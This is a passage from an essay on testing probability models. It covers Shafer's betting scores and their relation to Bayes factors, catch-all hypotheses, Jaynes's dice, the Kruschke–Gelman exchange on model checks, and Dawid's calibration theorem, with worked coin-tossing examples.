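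A defender of independent tosses could answer that the skeptic has beaten only the uniform prior, and that the coin may have some fixed θ that the prior didn't favour. The skeptic can then play a separate game against each value of θ, using the same rival. Shafer takes the smallest of the scores as the score against the whole set. The smallest is the score against θ = 1/2, which is 2¹⁰⁰/19,800, or about 6 × 10²⁵. A score this high discredits independence with a constant θ, whatever the prior.

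The distinction matters more when scores are small. A skeptic who bet against the Bayesian model on the hypothesis that the coin was exactly fair would have multiplied the stake by 8 after either sequence, including the ordinary-looking B. This shows only that the uniform prior is too spread out for a coin whose true θ is close to one half. The smallest score over all values of θ would be 1, because the forecaster with θ = 1/2 would have offered exactly the odds the skeptic bet at.

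### How a betting score differs from a Bayes factor

The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ is the same as the Bayes factor between the two models. This follows from the rules of the game. If P is the model's distribution and S is the bet, then multiplying S by P gives a set of numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. They therefore form a probability distribution, Q, and the betting score is

S(data) = Q(data) / P(data)

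Every bet has such an implied alternative, and any alternative can be used to define a bet. But a Bayes factor is a betting score only against the mixture of hypotheses in its denominator, and not necessarily against each hypothesis in that mixture, as the example of the exactly fair coin shows.

Even when the Bayes factor equals the bet's payoff, people use the two numbers differently. A Bayesian combines the Bayes factor with prior odds, whereas a skeptic betting against the model only reports how much the bet made. The skeptic doesn't have to believe in the rival model or give it a prior probability. Shafer allows bets based on a hunch or a whim, and a skeptic may even doubt that any probability distribution describes the phenomenon.

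In this game, the uniform distribution for s is only a way of dividing the stake among strategies, one for each value of s, and not a prior. Someone who thinks the division is foolish can expect the skeptic to make less money, but can't dismiss a large win for that reason.

A large score can therefore discredit the model without making the implied alternative credible. After sequence A, someone might conclude that the coin sticks to one face, that a prankster turned it over halfway through, or that someone invented the record. The bet succeeded because these explanations all differ from independent tossing in a similar way. To judge which is more credible by updating, one would first need a prior probability for each.

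Losing the bet is also weak evidence for the model. Suppose the skeptic had suspected that the coin favoured heads and bet throughout on θ = 0.6. Sequence A would have reduced the stake to 13 per cent of its original value, even though the sequence is extremely improbable for a fair coin. After a low score, Shafer advises trying a rather different bet next time.

De Finetti used bets to reveal beliefs, whereas here they test the model. A forecaster can offer coherent odds, meaning odds that nobody could exploit with certainty, and still lose heavily. Vovk points out that coherence alone doesn't connect forecasts with reality. In this game, the skeptic's wins and losses make that connection.

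### Stopping or continuing a test at will

Joseph Rhine's laboratory at Duke University ran experiments on extrasensory perception and stopped testing each subject when the success rate looked significant. The mathematician Joseph Greenwood introduced the term "optional stopping" when trying to correct for this. Betting scores need no correction, because Ville's inequality applies no matter when a skeptic stops.

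Shafer distinguishes this from optional continuation, in which researchers look at their first results and then decide whether to do something unplanned, perhaps a new kind of experiment. Ville's inequality does not by itself justify optional continuation, because it assumes that the skeptic chose a complete strategy at the start. Applying Cournot's principle in its usual form would require a probability distribution covering every experiment the researchers might have designed if earlier results had been different, which hardly anyone could write down. In the betting game, the researchers only need to carry their remaining capital into the next experiment.

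Betting can also test a forecaster who improvises. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day on a whim whether to give probabilities for rain or for the temperature at ten o'clock, so there is no overall probability distribution to test. But if a skeptic starts with one dollar, bets against these forecasts by risking only that dollar and any winnings, and has 1,000 dollars after a year or two, this is convincing evidence that the forecasts are poor.

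Carrying capital forward can also give a fairer score for a long search. In another of Shafer's examples, a scientist tests 20 chemicals at the 5 per cent level and finds an effect only with the last. If each test is an all-or-nothing bet of one dollar, she has spent 20 dollars and won 20, for a score of 1. Suppose she had instead made more flexible bets with a single dollar, reinvesting it each time, and each experiment had multiplied it by 1.2. Her final score would be about 38, although no experiment looked impressive on its own.

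In *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, Shafer (2026) considers this a major advantage for researchers who search opportunistically. Other methods require them to say what they would have done if each earlier test had come out differently, and such accounts are rarely convincing after the fact. A bettor needs no overall plan, but must make each bet before looking at the relevant data. So if a researcher plots all 100 tosses, notices the two runs and then claims she would have bet on repetition, she has no betting score.

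### Shafer's five principles

In *ERCIM News* in 2026, Shafer proposed five principles to replace the single rule that improbable events don't happen:

1. **Testing by betting.** A bettor discredits a forecaster by obtaining a large score from successive bets, starting with a unit stake and never adding capital.
2. **Multiple discredit.** A bettor who obtains a large score against each of several forecasters of the same outcome discredits them all.
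3. **Cournot's principle, disciplined.** If a forecaster has consistently withstood certain betting strategies, one may predict that the forecaster will withstand a similar strategy in the future.
4. **Point prediction.** If someone can reproduce a payoff with bets of a kind that the forecaster has withstood, the cost of doing so can serve as a prediction of the payoff.
5. **Statistical estimation.** A prediction based on the third or fourth principle may concern outcomes that nobody observes. It can then support conclusions about related unknown quantities.

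The second principle justifies using the smallest score against independent tosses, because a skeptic who divides a stake among games against several forecasters and multiplies every part by a large factor also multiplies the total by a large factor. The fourth does for expected values what the third does for high probabilities. Shafer illustrates the fifth with a measuring instrument. If the instrument has performed well on known quantities, we may predict that its average error on an unknown quantity will be small. We can't observe that error, but the prediction limits what the unknown quantity could be.

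The third principle changes Cournot's original idea the most. Before anyone predicts that an improbable event won't happen, Shafer also wants a record of failed bets against the forecaster. For example, a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ of producing 50 heads followed by 50 tails. To justify predicting that this won't happen, people must also have tried similar bets against the fair-coin model and failed to make money. Centuries of gambling provide such a record for ordinary coins. A new model of financial crashes has no such record, so its tiny probabilities don't yet justify any predictions.

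This makes the principle a form of induction, as Shafer acknowledges, and it raises the familiar difficulty that someone must decide which strategies are similar. Sequence A, for example, would pass a test based on bets on the share of heads but fail one based on bets on the order of the tosses. Shafer's requirement at least makes clear which tests a prediction depends on.

The first and third principles differ in the evidence they require. Predicting that a bet will fail requires a track record, but a bettor can discredit a forecaster at the first attempt. If the coin had never been tossed before, sequence A would still count against the model of independent tosses, even though nobody would have been entitled to predict that it wouldn't happen.

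### Who chooses the bet?

Anyone may choose the bet, which is also the method's main practical weakness, because a bad choice can miss an obvious fault, as the bet on θ = 0.6 did. For a skeptic with an alternative Q in mind, Shafer usually recommends the bet Q/P, which maximises the expected logarithm of the score if Q is true. John Kelly showed in 1956 that the logarithm is the right quantity for a gambler who reinvests, because capital grows by multiplication and logarithms turn products into sums.

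A skeptic can also check beforehand whether a bet is worth making. Shafer calculates an "implied target" by averaging the logarithm of the score under the alternative, Q, and exponentiating the result. For the bet on repeated faces against a fair coin, the target for 100 tosses is about 30 million, so the experiment is well worth doing. In one of his own examples, the model gives a measurement a mean of 0 and the alternative gives it a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 10, so the target is only 1.005. If the measurement is 30, the tail probability is about 0.001, but the bet returns only 1.34 times the stake because such a result is nearly as improbable under the alternative.

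A skeptic with several suspicions can divide the stake among them. If the bet on repeated faces had received only a thousandth of the stake, sequence A would still have produced a score of about 5 × 10²³. Dividing the stake has the same effect as counting the patterns that an analyst would have found striking, since considering a thousand patterns reduces the strength of the evidence by a factor of a thousand. But the skeptic lists the patterns before the tosses.

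When the possible bets form a continuous range, the skeptic can spread the stake over all of them. According to *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026), this gives a valid test without a single fixed bet, but it leaves open how to spread the stake. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) describes another approach, which uses past data to estimate the best fraction of capital to bet next. For the repeated-face bet, the two approaches coincide, because spreading the stake evenly over s leads to the same bets as estimating the chance of a change, before each toss, from the changes so far.

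Betting against the model does not help a skeptic who never thinks to bet on the order of the tosses. This limitation is more severe for updating, which requires a rival model credible enough to deserve a prior probability, while betting requires only some idea of where the model might fail.

### How large must a score be?

In 2020, Shafer suggested that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Vovk borrows the scale that Jeffreys proposed for Bayes factors:

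| Score | Evidence against the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | None |
| 1 to 3.2 | Barely worth mentioning |
| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial |
| 10 to 32 | Strong |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive |

A skeptic can win 100 times the stake on a result with a tail probability of 0.01 only by betting on exactly that tail before seeing the result, so the tail probability alone does not justify a score of 100. Shafer suggests converting a tail probability p into a score of 1/√p − 1, which gives about 3.5 for 0.05, 9 for 0.01 and 999 for one in a million. The formula is fair in the sense that its average is 1 when the model is right and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Many other formulas are fair in this sense, and Shafer admits he prefers this one because it is easy to remember.

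By 2026, his answer to how large a score must be was "It depends." He finds cautious, expert betting over many rounds more persuasive than careless betting based on magical thinking. This is sensible, but it makes the method less independent of prior beliefs. If an astrologer and a physicist each multiply their stakes by 100, most people will take the physicist's result more seriously, and a Bayesian would say that those people are using prior probabilities without writing them down. For sequence A, the score is so large that the bettor's reputation hardly matters.

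### Loss of power against fixed-sample tests

Flexible bets generally have less power than conventional tests, meaning that they are less likely to detect a model's faults. They need stronger data to reach a given score than a conventional test needs to reject at the corresponding level. Suppose we measure something n times, with independent errors between −1 and 1, and want a score of 20 against the hypothesis that the errors average zero. With a betting strategy that Shafer describes, the average error has to exceed 2.72/√n. A conventional test at the 5 per cent level, with a sample size fixed in advance, requires about 2.0/√n. The betting strategy therefore needs about 85 per cent more measurements to detect the same average error.

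No single strategy can guarantee the 2.72 at every n, although Shafer presents it that way. If the errors are fair coin tosses worth 1 or −1, their average will sooner or later exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√n, but by Ville's inequality a strategy has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching a score of 20. The strategy has to be chosen for a particular n. A skeptic who wants to be able to stop at any time must demand a larger multiple of 1/√n as the data accumulate.

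For example, suppose a skeptic bets against a fair coin by spreading the stake evenly over all values of θ. To reach a score of 20, the number of heads must differ from the expected number by about 3.2 standard deviations after 100 tosses, 3.8 after 10,000 and 4.4 after a million. A conventional test requires only about 2 in each case. With the 501,288 heads of the Jeffreys–Lindley example, this skeptic would have lost about 97 per cent of the stake. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* explains that the size of this disadvantage depends on how much of the stake goes to bets that would profit from a slight bias, which is very little when the stake is spread evenly over θ.

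Shafer replies that researchers can choose the bet to suit the situation. If they will test the model only once, with a fixed number of tosses, they can place an all-or-nothing bet on the rejection region of the best conventional test. No other bet has a better chance of returning 20 times the stake, so they lose no statistical power by betting instead of using the conventional test.

But this choice can mislead near the boundary. Suppose a measurement has a mean of 0 under the model and 37 under the alternative, with a standard deviation of 10 under both, and the result is 16.5. The all-or-nothing bet at the 5 per cent level returns 20 times the stake, even though the result is closer to 0 than to 37. The flexible bet Q/P loses about half the stake, correctly reflecting that the data fit the original model slightly better. If other researchers are likely to test the model again, the flexible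 bet also leaves some capital for the next experiment, while a failed all-or-nothing bet leaves none.

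## Can a model be rejected when no alternative has been stated?

A skeptic who bets against a model needs at least a hunch about where it might fail, and a Bayesian who calculates a Bayes factor needs a second model. An analyst with neither might believe that a coin's chance of heads, θ, is either 0.4 or 0.6, think both values equally likely, and then see 90 heads in 100 tosses.

Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so updating favours 0.6 by 1.5⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁴ to 1. Yet a coin with θ = 0.6 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of landing heads 90 or more times. Almost anyone who saw the record would conclude that θ is near 0.9.

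If someone had named "90 or more heads" in advance, a follower of Cournot's principle would reject both values, but a strict Bayesian does not see this as an option. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who argued in 1995 that if a model contains every distribution someone is willing to consider, rejecting all of them means giving up on probability models. If the person would consider others, those belong in the model too.

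### What updating does when every hypothesis is false

The usual measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the data really come from a distribution q, the divergence of a hypothesis p is the average, under q, of the logarithm of q/p:

D = E[ln(q(y) / p(y))]

It is zero if p and q agree and positive otherwise. For a coin that really lands heads 90 per cent of the time, this becomes

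D = 0.9 ln(0.9/θ) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − θ))

which is 0.226 for θ = 0.6 and 0.551 for θ = 0.4. The difference, 0.324, is the average amount by which each toss moves the logarithm of the odds towards 0.6. Over 100 tosses it adds up to 32.4, and e to the power 32.4 is the 10¹⁴ we started with.

The statistician Robert Berk published an early version of the general result in 1966. In Gelman and Shalizi's form, the posterior probability of a hypothesis shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−n(D − D*)), where n is the number of observations, D is the hypothesis's divergence from the true distribution, and D* is the smallest divergence of any stated hypothesis. The probability of every hypothesis except the closest therefore falls exponentially fast. For the closest hypothesis, D equals D*, which is 0.226 per toss in this case, so the two cancel and its probability does not shrink, however badly it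 fits.

The closest hypothesis in this sense can be a poor guide to practical predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time and the model allows only θ = 0.5 and θ = 1. The first tail eliminates θ = 1, which gave tails a probability of zero, and leaves the analyst permanently certain that θ = 0.5. Someone who predicted heads every time would be right 99 times out of 100.

The posterior may also never settle. If the coin is fair and the model allows only 0.4 and 0.6, both are equally close to the truth, and the odds between them depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails typically leads by around 67, which gives odds of hundreds of billions to 1 in favor of one wrong value. If the tossing continues, the odds will eventually favor the other wrong value just as strongly.

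The analyst cannot detect this from inside the model. A theorem of the American mathematician Joseph Doob guarantees, under certain conditions, that a Bayesian's posterior will converge on the truth with probability 1. But this is the Bayesian's own probability, and the two-value model gives probability zero to a coin that keeps landing heads 90 per cent of the time. Gelman and Shalizi compare the situation to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer cannot fully supervise an employee. Here the principal is the scientist, who wrote down the prior without really believing it, and the agent is an imaginary reasoner, or a piece of software, that can only update.

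### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

The usual Bayesian remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Suppose the analyst gives it a prior probability of 1/1000 and divides the rest equally between the two listed hypotheses, 0.4 and 0.6. Before updating, the analyst must also decide how probable the observed tosses are if the catch-all is true.

One possible catch-all lets θ be anything between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. The observed sequence has a probability of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ under the catch-all and 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴ under θ = 0.6. After including the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, the posterior odds are about a million to 1 in favor of the catch-all. They would still be 500,000 to 1 if θ = 0.6 had started with all the prior probability not given to the catch-all.

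Another analyst might think "none of the above" should not favour any result, and so treat all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences as equally likely under it. The observed sequence then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the odds favour 0.6 over the catch-all by about 700 million to 1. The two analysts agree about the data, the listed hypotheses and every prior probability, but reach opposite conclusions.

| What the catch-all predicts | Odds between the catch-all and θ = 0.6 |
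|---|---|
| θ uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 million to 1 for the catch-all |
| θ exactly 0.9 | 13 million to 1 for the catch-all |
| θ uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 | 13,000 to 1 for θ = 0.6 |
| All sequences equally likely | 700 million to 1 for θ = 0.6 |
| Exactly the observed sequence | 2 × 10²¹ to 1 for the catch-all |

Treating all sequences as equally likely amounts to claiming that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, which is a definite claim rather than an admission of ignorance. The catch-all in the last row is at the other extreme. Like the earlier hypothesis that somebody rigged the tosses to produce exactly sequence B, it loses its advantage once we divide its prior probability among all the sequences it might have specified.

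That prior probability matters much less here. If we reduce it to one in a million, the posterior odds still favor the catch-all with a uniform θ by about 1,000 to 1. If we raise it to one half, the odds are still about 700,000 to 1 against the catch-all with equally likely sequences.

Commenters in an online forum ran into the same difficulty while discussing *Non-Bayesianism for Bayesians*, a post inspired by Gelman and Shalizi. One thought that any sane reasoner would include "something else" among the hypotheses. Another asked how, since a statistician who uses simulations must be able to generate data from every hypothesis. The first suggested defining "something else" as any possibility not already on the list, but with that definition the statistician still wouldn't know what data to expect from it.

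### Very improbable theories that cannot be ignored

Leaving out a catch-all can be unsafe even if its prior probability is tiny. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, show this with an urn of 10¹⁵ balls. According to theory A, every ball is labelled A except for one, which is labelled Z. Theory B says the same with B in place of A, and so on through the alphabet, until theory Z says that every ball is labelled Z. Theory A's prior probability is about 1/2, theory B's is about 1/4, and each later theory's is half the one before, so theory Z's is about 1.5 in 100 million.

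To save effort, an analyst leaves out theories X, Y and Z, which together have a prior probability of about one in ten million. Someone then draws a ball labelled Z. The remaining theories all gave this draw the same tiny probability, so updating changes nothing and theory A keeps its probability of 1/2. Had the analyst included theory Z, the probability of A would have fallen to about 3 in 100 million.

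Fitelson and Thomason conclude that an analyst may ignore unstated theories only if none of them would make the observation very probable, or if at least one stated theory already makes it reasonably probable. They suspect that often neither condition has held when scientists have observed something very surprising.

Both conditions clearly fail for the 90 heads, but we can see this only if we describe the data by the number of heads rather than the exact sequence. Even a coin with θ = 0.9 gives the exact sequence a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low to call reasonable. The same coin gives 90 heads in any order a probability of 13 per cent, while a coin with θ = 0.6 gives that number only 2 in 100 billion. A low probability is therefore a reason for concern only if we have some idea of how high it could have been.

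### A proposal from cosmology

Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2008), in *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison*, try to supply that idea without describing an alternative. They add an unknown model, X, to the list of known models and define "doubt" as its posterior probability:

doubt = P(X) P(data | X) / [P(X) P(data | X) + Σ P(Mᵢ) P(data | Mᵢ)]

The sum in the denominator covers the known models, Mᵢ. They consider prior doubts between about one in 100,000 and one in ten plausible. To set P(data | X), they assume the unknown model would fit roughly as well as a correct model usually does, and subtract a penalty for each of its adjustable quantities. They then lower this value until chance alone would increase doubt about a correct model in only a chosen share of cases, such as 1 per cent.

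In the test case, the data follow a sloping line, but the only known model is a constant. In all 1,000 simulated data sets, five data points were enough to raise the doubt about this model from one in 100,000 to almost 1. The calibration matters when the model is correct, because with a less cautious target, doubt about the correct model increased in about 14 per cent of simulations with 100 data points.

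The method works as an alarm, but X is not a real hypothesis, because its probabilities need not add up to 1. Once the analyst has fixed the target, P(data | X) is the same number for every possible data set of a given size. For the coin, a catch-all that gave every sequence of 100 tosses a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would beat θ = 0.6 after the 90 heads, but its probabilities would add up to about 10 billion.

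With a single known model, doubt increases exactly when that model assigns the data a lower probability than the target. The method is then a significance test that reports its result as a posterior probability. Starkman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach shares some of its philosophy with non-Bayesian statistics, and that Bayesians should, strictly speaking, have little interest in data sets that did not occur.

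### Jaynes's dice

Some problems have a natural catch-all. In the mid-nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times, and Edwin Jaynes later used the record to illustrate his methods. *Wolf’s Dice*, a forum post, analyses the same data. These are the results for the white die:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times rolled | 3,246 | 3,449 | 2,897 | 2,841 | 3,635 | 3,932 |

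A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of 53. We can reject fairness by updating without a theory of what was wrong with this die. The rolls favor a catch-all model, which allows any six probabilities and puts a uniform prior over the combinations, by roughly 10⁵⁰ to 1 over the fair die. The catch-all still assumes independent rolls, so it would not detect a tendency to repeat the previous result.

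Jaynes also looked for physical causes. Threes and fours, which are on opposite faces, came up too seldom, as they would if the die were slightly too long between those faces. This is a likely manufacturing fault, because it is easier to cut an accurate square than to match the third dimension to it. High numbers came up too often, perhaps because a face with six hollowed-out spots is lighter than the opposite face with one. A model with one adjustable quantity for each fault reduces the chi-squared statistic, which measures the total misfit, from 271 to about 9, which is still a little high for three remaining degrees of freedom.

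Gelman recalls that this example influenced him because he had rarely seen such reasoning in statistics. Jaynes started from a model he had physical reasons to take seriously, found data that contradicted it, and then expanded it. Statisticians more often set up a hypothesis only in order to reject it. In a comment on Gelman's post, Mayo objected that a better fit does not by itself justify inferring a particular new model, since many others could fix the misfit equally well. Gelman replied that he uses checks to find problems with a model he already wants to use. He added that it is normal to keep using a model after finding that it doesn't fit, because a better one would be too hard to compute or understand.

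Jaynes could also judge a model before anyone proposed a rival, by calculating the most that a rival of a certain kind could improve on it. Schiffels (2017), in *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives*, a blog post about Jaynes's treatment of significance tests, gives the example of 55 heads in 100 tosses. Among models with independent tosses and a constant θ, the best rival to a fair coin is θ = 0.55, which makes these tosses only 1.65 times as probable as a fair coin does. After 90 heads, by contrast, the best rival to θ = 0.6 makes the tosses about 7 billion times as probable as θ = 0.6 does.

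The logarithm of this limit is usually close to half the chi-squared statistic. For the white die, it is 135.4, compared with 271/2 = 135.5. We can therefore read a chi-squared test as a measure of how much the data could favor the best rival, even though we run the test without specifying one. But the limit applies only to the kinds of rival we consider. For sequence A, the limit for rivals to the fair coin is exactly 1 unless we include rivals in which the tosses are not independent.

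### Confidence inside and outside an argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander (2010) argues that we should always allow for an unstated fault in a model. Suppose a model gives an incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. Political scientists misunderstand their subject, programmers make mistakes and websites swap the candidates' names more often than once in a billion times. Even someone with no other information about the election should therefore be much less confident of the result than the model's probability implies.

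Suppose we give the model a 99 per cent chance of being sound, and the incumbent an even chance of winning if it isn't. The incumbent's chance of losing is then about 0.5 per cent. If the incumbent loses, the probability that the model was flawed rises from 1 per cent to 99.99998 per cent. This is the same calculation as for the catch-all, with "the model is flawed" as the extra hypothesis.

But Alexander would not make this adjustment if Bob won a lottery with a billion players. Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, but a rigged draw is no more likely to favour him than anyone else. The incumbent's defeat and Bob's win are equally improbable under their models, but only the defeat casts doubt on its model.

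Another of Alexander's examples is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. Some people put the chance as low as 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions countless times without harm. Alexander replied that someone who is only 99 per cent sure this argument is sound can use it to reduce the estimated risk by a factor of 100 at most. Physicists had found a possible gap in the argument, because black holes from cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the collider might stay inside it. They closed the gap with another argument, about white dwarf stars.

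*Advancing Certainty*, a post from earlier in 2010 by the user komponisto, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the probability that a model is wrong must itself be part of the model, and that people need reasons for it, as for any other belief. Past scientific errors are a weak reason if others have since found and removed their causes. When a prediction fails, according to the post, we should find and repair the fault rather than promise to be less confident in future.

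A commenter pointed to experiments in which people who claimed to be 99 per cent sure were wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Komponisto agreed that such results should shift physicists' probabilities somewhat, but found it absurd to raise the probability that a marble statue will wave its arm from almost nothing to 1 per cent. A reply suggested that someone who did see the statue wave would revive an explanation they had given perhaps a one in a million chance, such as a prankster with a duplicate statue, rather than one with a probability of almost nothing.

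I think komponisto is right that the probability of a flaw needs reasons, but general reasons are often available. Someone who knows how often published election forecasts contain serious errors has a good basis for a prior probability of a flaw, even without suspecting any particular error. It is usually harder to say what observations to expect if there is a flaw.

### Kruschke's exchange with Gelman and Shalizi

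Bayesians who check their models disagree mainly about what conclusions a failed check justifies. Gelman and Shalizi hold that it can be enough to reject a model. They cite certain social network models that, after fitting, produced two kinds of network, neither of which looked anything like the real one, although the averages matched. Researchers could tell that these models were wrong before anyone had better ones. Likewise, physicists don't need a replacement theory to agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics cannot both be completely right, since the two contradict each other.

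Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checks are important for escaping a bad set of hypotheses. But Kruschke argues that a check should only suggest where to build a larger, explicit model, and that Bayesian estimation of that model should decide the question. The paper illustrates the danger of relying on a tail probability with two examples based on simulated data.

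In the first, Kruschke fits a straight line with normally distributed errors to 50 data points that appear to curve upwards. To measure the curvature, Kruschke adds the errors at the two ends of the line and subtracts the two in the middle. The tail probability is 0.116, so the check does not reject the straight line. Kruschke then fits a larger model that allows a curve and occasional large errors. The estimated curvature is 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which excludes zero. The data came from a curve of this kind.

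The second example starts from the larger model, which is correct. Kruschke looks for something odd in the data, thinks the outliers look slightly twisted around the centre, and invents a statistic to measure this. The tail probability is 0.032, so by the usual standard the check rejects the true model.

The first example shows the danger of badly chosen statistics, but it doesn't discredit checks in general. Its statistic uses only four of the 50 points. The straight-line model also accommodates the outliers with errors roughly six times as wide as the larger model's, which easily hide the curve. A check for outliers might well have exposed the problem. The second example breaks the requirement to name the statistic in advance, so followers of Cournot's principle would not accept the rejection either.

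Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, concede that Kruschke is "perhaps correct" that someone could make the comparison in a Bayesian way. They imagine programming a computer to do all of data analysis. It could already do the updating, and could perhaps build larger models from a stock of parts, but they do not know how it would judge whether simulated data look enough like the real data. They also admit to Mayo that they have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter, and that they still struggle with this in their applied work.

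Part of the disagreement arises because "reject" can mean either concluding that a model is wrong or replacing it. An analyst can conclude that a coin's probability of heads is neither 0.4 nor 0.6 without having another value in mind. But forecasting the next toss requires some probability, and the failed check doesn't supply one. Bickel (2014), in *Inference after checking multiple Bayesian models for data conflict*, considers this the main weakness of model checking. The usual advice is to revise the model, but analysts who keep revising until a model passes are fitting it to the data they wanted to test it on.

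Bickel instead recommends starting with a large class of models, discarding those that conflict with the data and basing conclusions on all that remain. For example, we could discard every value of θ that makes the data at least 8 times less probable than a uniform prior does. After 90 heads, the values from about 0.79 to 0.97 remain, and any forecast in that range is acceptable. But if the class had contained only 0.4 and 0.6, no values would have remained. The method therefore still needs alternatives at the start of the analysis, as the catch-all does.

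### When surprise can count as evidence for something unstated

A reader of Gelman's blog post *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)* suggested, as a compromise, that people who say a model fits terribly are really judging that a much more probable alternative must be easy to find. On this view, checking informally approximates updating over a larger set of hypotheses, and it becomes strictly valid only when someone examines that set. Gelman replied, "Fair enough," but added that he does not assign or calculate such probabilities when he checks a model.

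We can make the compromise precise by writing M for the stated model, U for the claim that something unstated is true, and E for the surprising event:

P(U | E) / P(M | E) = [P(U) × P(E | U)] / [P(M) × P(E | M)]

As in any Bayesian comparison, a small P(E | M) counts against M only if P(E | U) is larger. The analyst does not need a complete set of predictions for U, because a lower bound on P(U) × P(E | U) is enough.

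For the 90 heads, suppose the analyst gives U a prior probability of 1/1000 and thinks that 90 or more heads has at least a one in a million chance under U. Both numbers seem cautious. Their product is 10⁻⁹, while the corresponding product for the stated model is about 10⁻¹¹, so the odds are now at least 85 to 1 that something unstated is true. The same calculation works for sequence A, using the event "at most two runs, with at least ten heads and at least ten tails", which has a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ under the model with a uniform θ. Even if this event had only a one in a billion chance under U, the odds on U would rise to nearly 400 to 1.

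This gives Cournot's principle a Bayesian justification, at least for some events. A threshold of one in a million makes sense if P(U) × P(E | U) is well above one in a million for that kind of event. This is plausible for long runs of the same result, which faulty equipment and careless fraud often produce. It is plausible for an arbitrary lottery ticket winning only if a stranger named that ticket before the draw, because someone who had rigged the draw would know the number.

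The analyst cannot choose P(E | U) freely after seeing the result, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events under U can add up to at most 1. At most a million such events can each have a probability of one in a million. If the analyst would have assigned that probability to whatever happened, the catch-all's probabilities add up to far more than 1, as in the cosmological proposal. The analyst can avoid this by naming the event in advance or by considering only events with short descriptions.

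An analyst may give U a very high probability and still have no forecast. If U means that θ has a uniform prior, the probability of heads on toss 101 is 91/102, or 89 per cent. If the analyst has only set a lower limit on P(E | U), the odds are at least 85 to 1 that 0.4 and 0.6 are both wrong, but the analyst has no other model from which to forecast toss 101.

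## Can a coherent Bayesian find fault with their own forecasts?

The analyst who saw 90 heads could reject both stated values of θ because the model was narrower than the analyst's own beliefs. When forecasts express everything a person believes, that person has no further beliefs with which to reject them. In 1982, Philip Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they are well calibrated. For example, they must be certain that in the long run it will rain on 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Few sensible forecasters are that certain of their calibration, and the result made Dawid less confident in coherence as a general theory of rational belief.

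### Eighty hot days out of a hundred

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who states a median each day for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. By definition, the forecaster gives the temperature an even chance of exceeding that median. This holds whatever the earlier temperatures were, because the forecaster already knew them when choosing the median. The forecaster's probability that the temperature exceeds the median on both of the first two days is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, and any particular pattern over 100 days has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. However complicated their beliefs about the weather, the forecaster must regard the exceedances as independent tosses of a fair coin.

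Now suppose that 80 of 100 temperatures exceed their medians. The forecaster had given 80 or more exceedances a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. For day 101, the forecaster states another median and must again give the temperature an even chance of exceeding it. The new median may be higher than the earlier ones, but the forecaster can't coherently suspect that it is still too low.

A poor model can easily lead to this situation. Suppose the forecaster assumes that the average temperature is constant but unknown, with a vague prior, so that each median is practically the average of the temperatures so far. If spring temperatures rise by 0.1 degrees a day, with a random variation of about 2.5 degrees, the medians will increasingly lag behind. The temperature will exceed the median on about 80 of the 100 days, and by the end the median will be about 5 degrees too low. Updating raises the medians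 too slowly, and it can't reveal the trend because the model doesn't include one.

The argument depends on feedback. Suppose someone instead states medians for 100 unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and sees no answers until the end. They might suspect that they habitually guess too low or too high, without knowing which, and think it equally likely that 70 per cent or 30 per cent of the true values will exceed their medians. Each value still has an even chance of exceeding its median, but these events are not independent. After learning that 80 of the 100 values did so, the person can coherently give a 70 per cent chance that the true value for another question from the same batch will exceed its median. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, find that people without feedback expect to be calibrated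 on a set of exchangeable events, whose order does not affect the probabilities they assign, only if they regard the events as independent. With feedback, coherent people always expect to be calibrated.

### The calibration theorem

Dawid's general theorem covers any series of events. Each day, the forecaster gives a probability to an event whose outcome will be known the next day. A critic selects days on which to compare the forecasts with the outcomes, such as all days with a forecast near 30 per cent or all days that follow a wet day. The critic may select days in any way, but must decide whether to include each one before its outcome is known. Otherwise the critic could pick only the dry days and make any forecaster look bad. Dawid calls selections that meet this condition admissible.

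Among the selected days up to day k, let pₖ be the share on which the event happened and πₖ the average forecast probability. If the selection continues forever, then, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution,

pₖ − πₖ → 0

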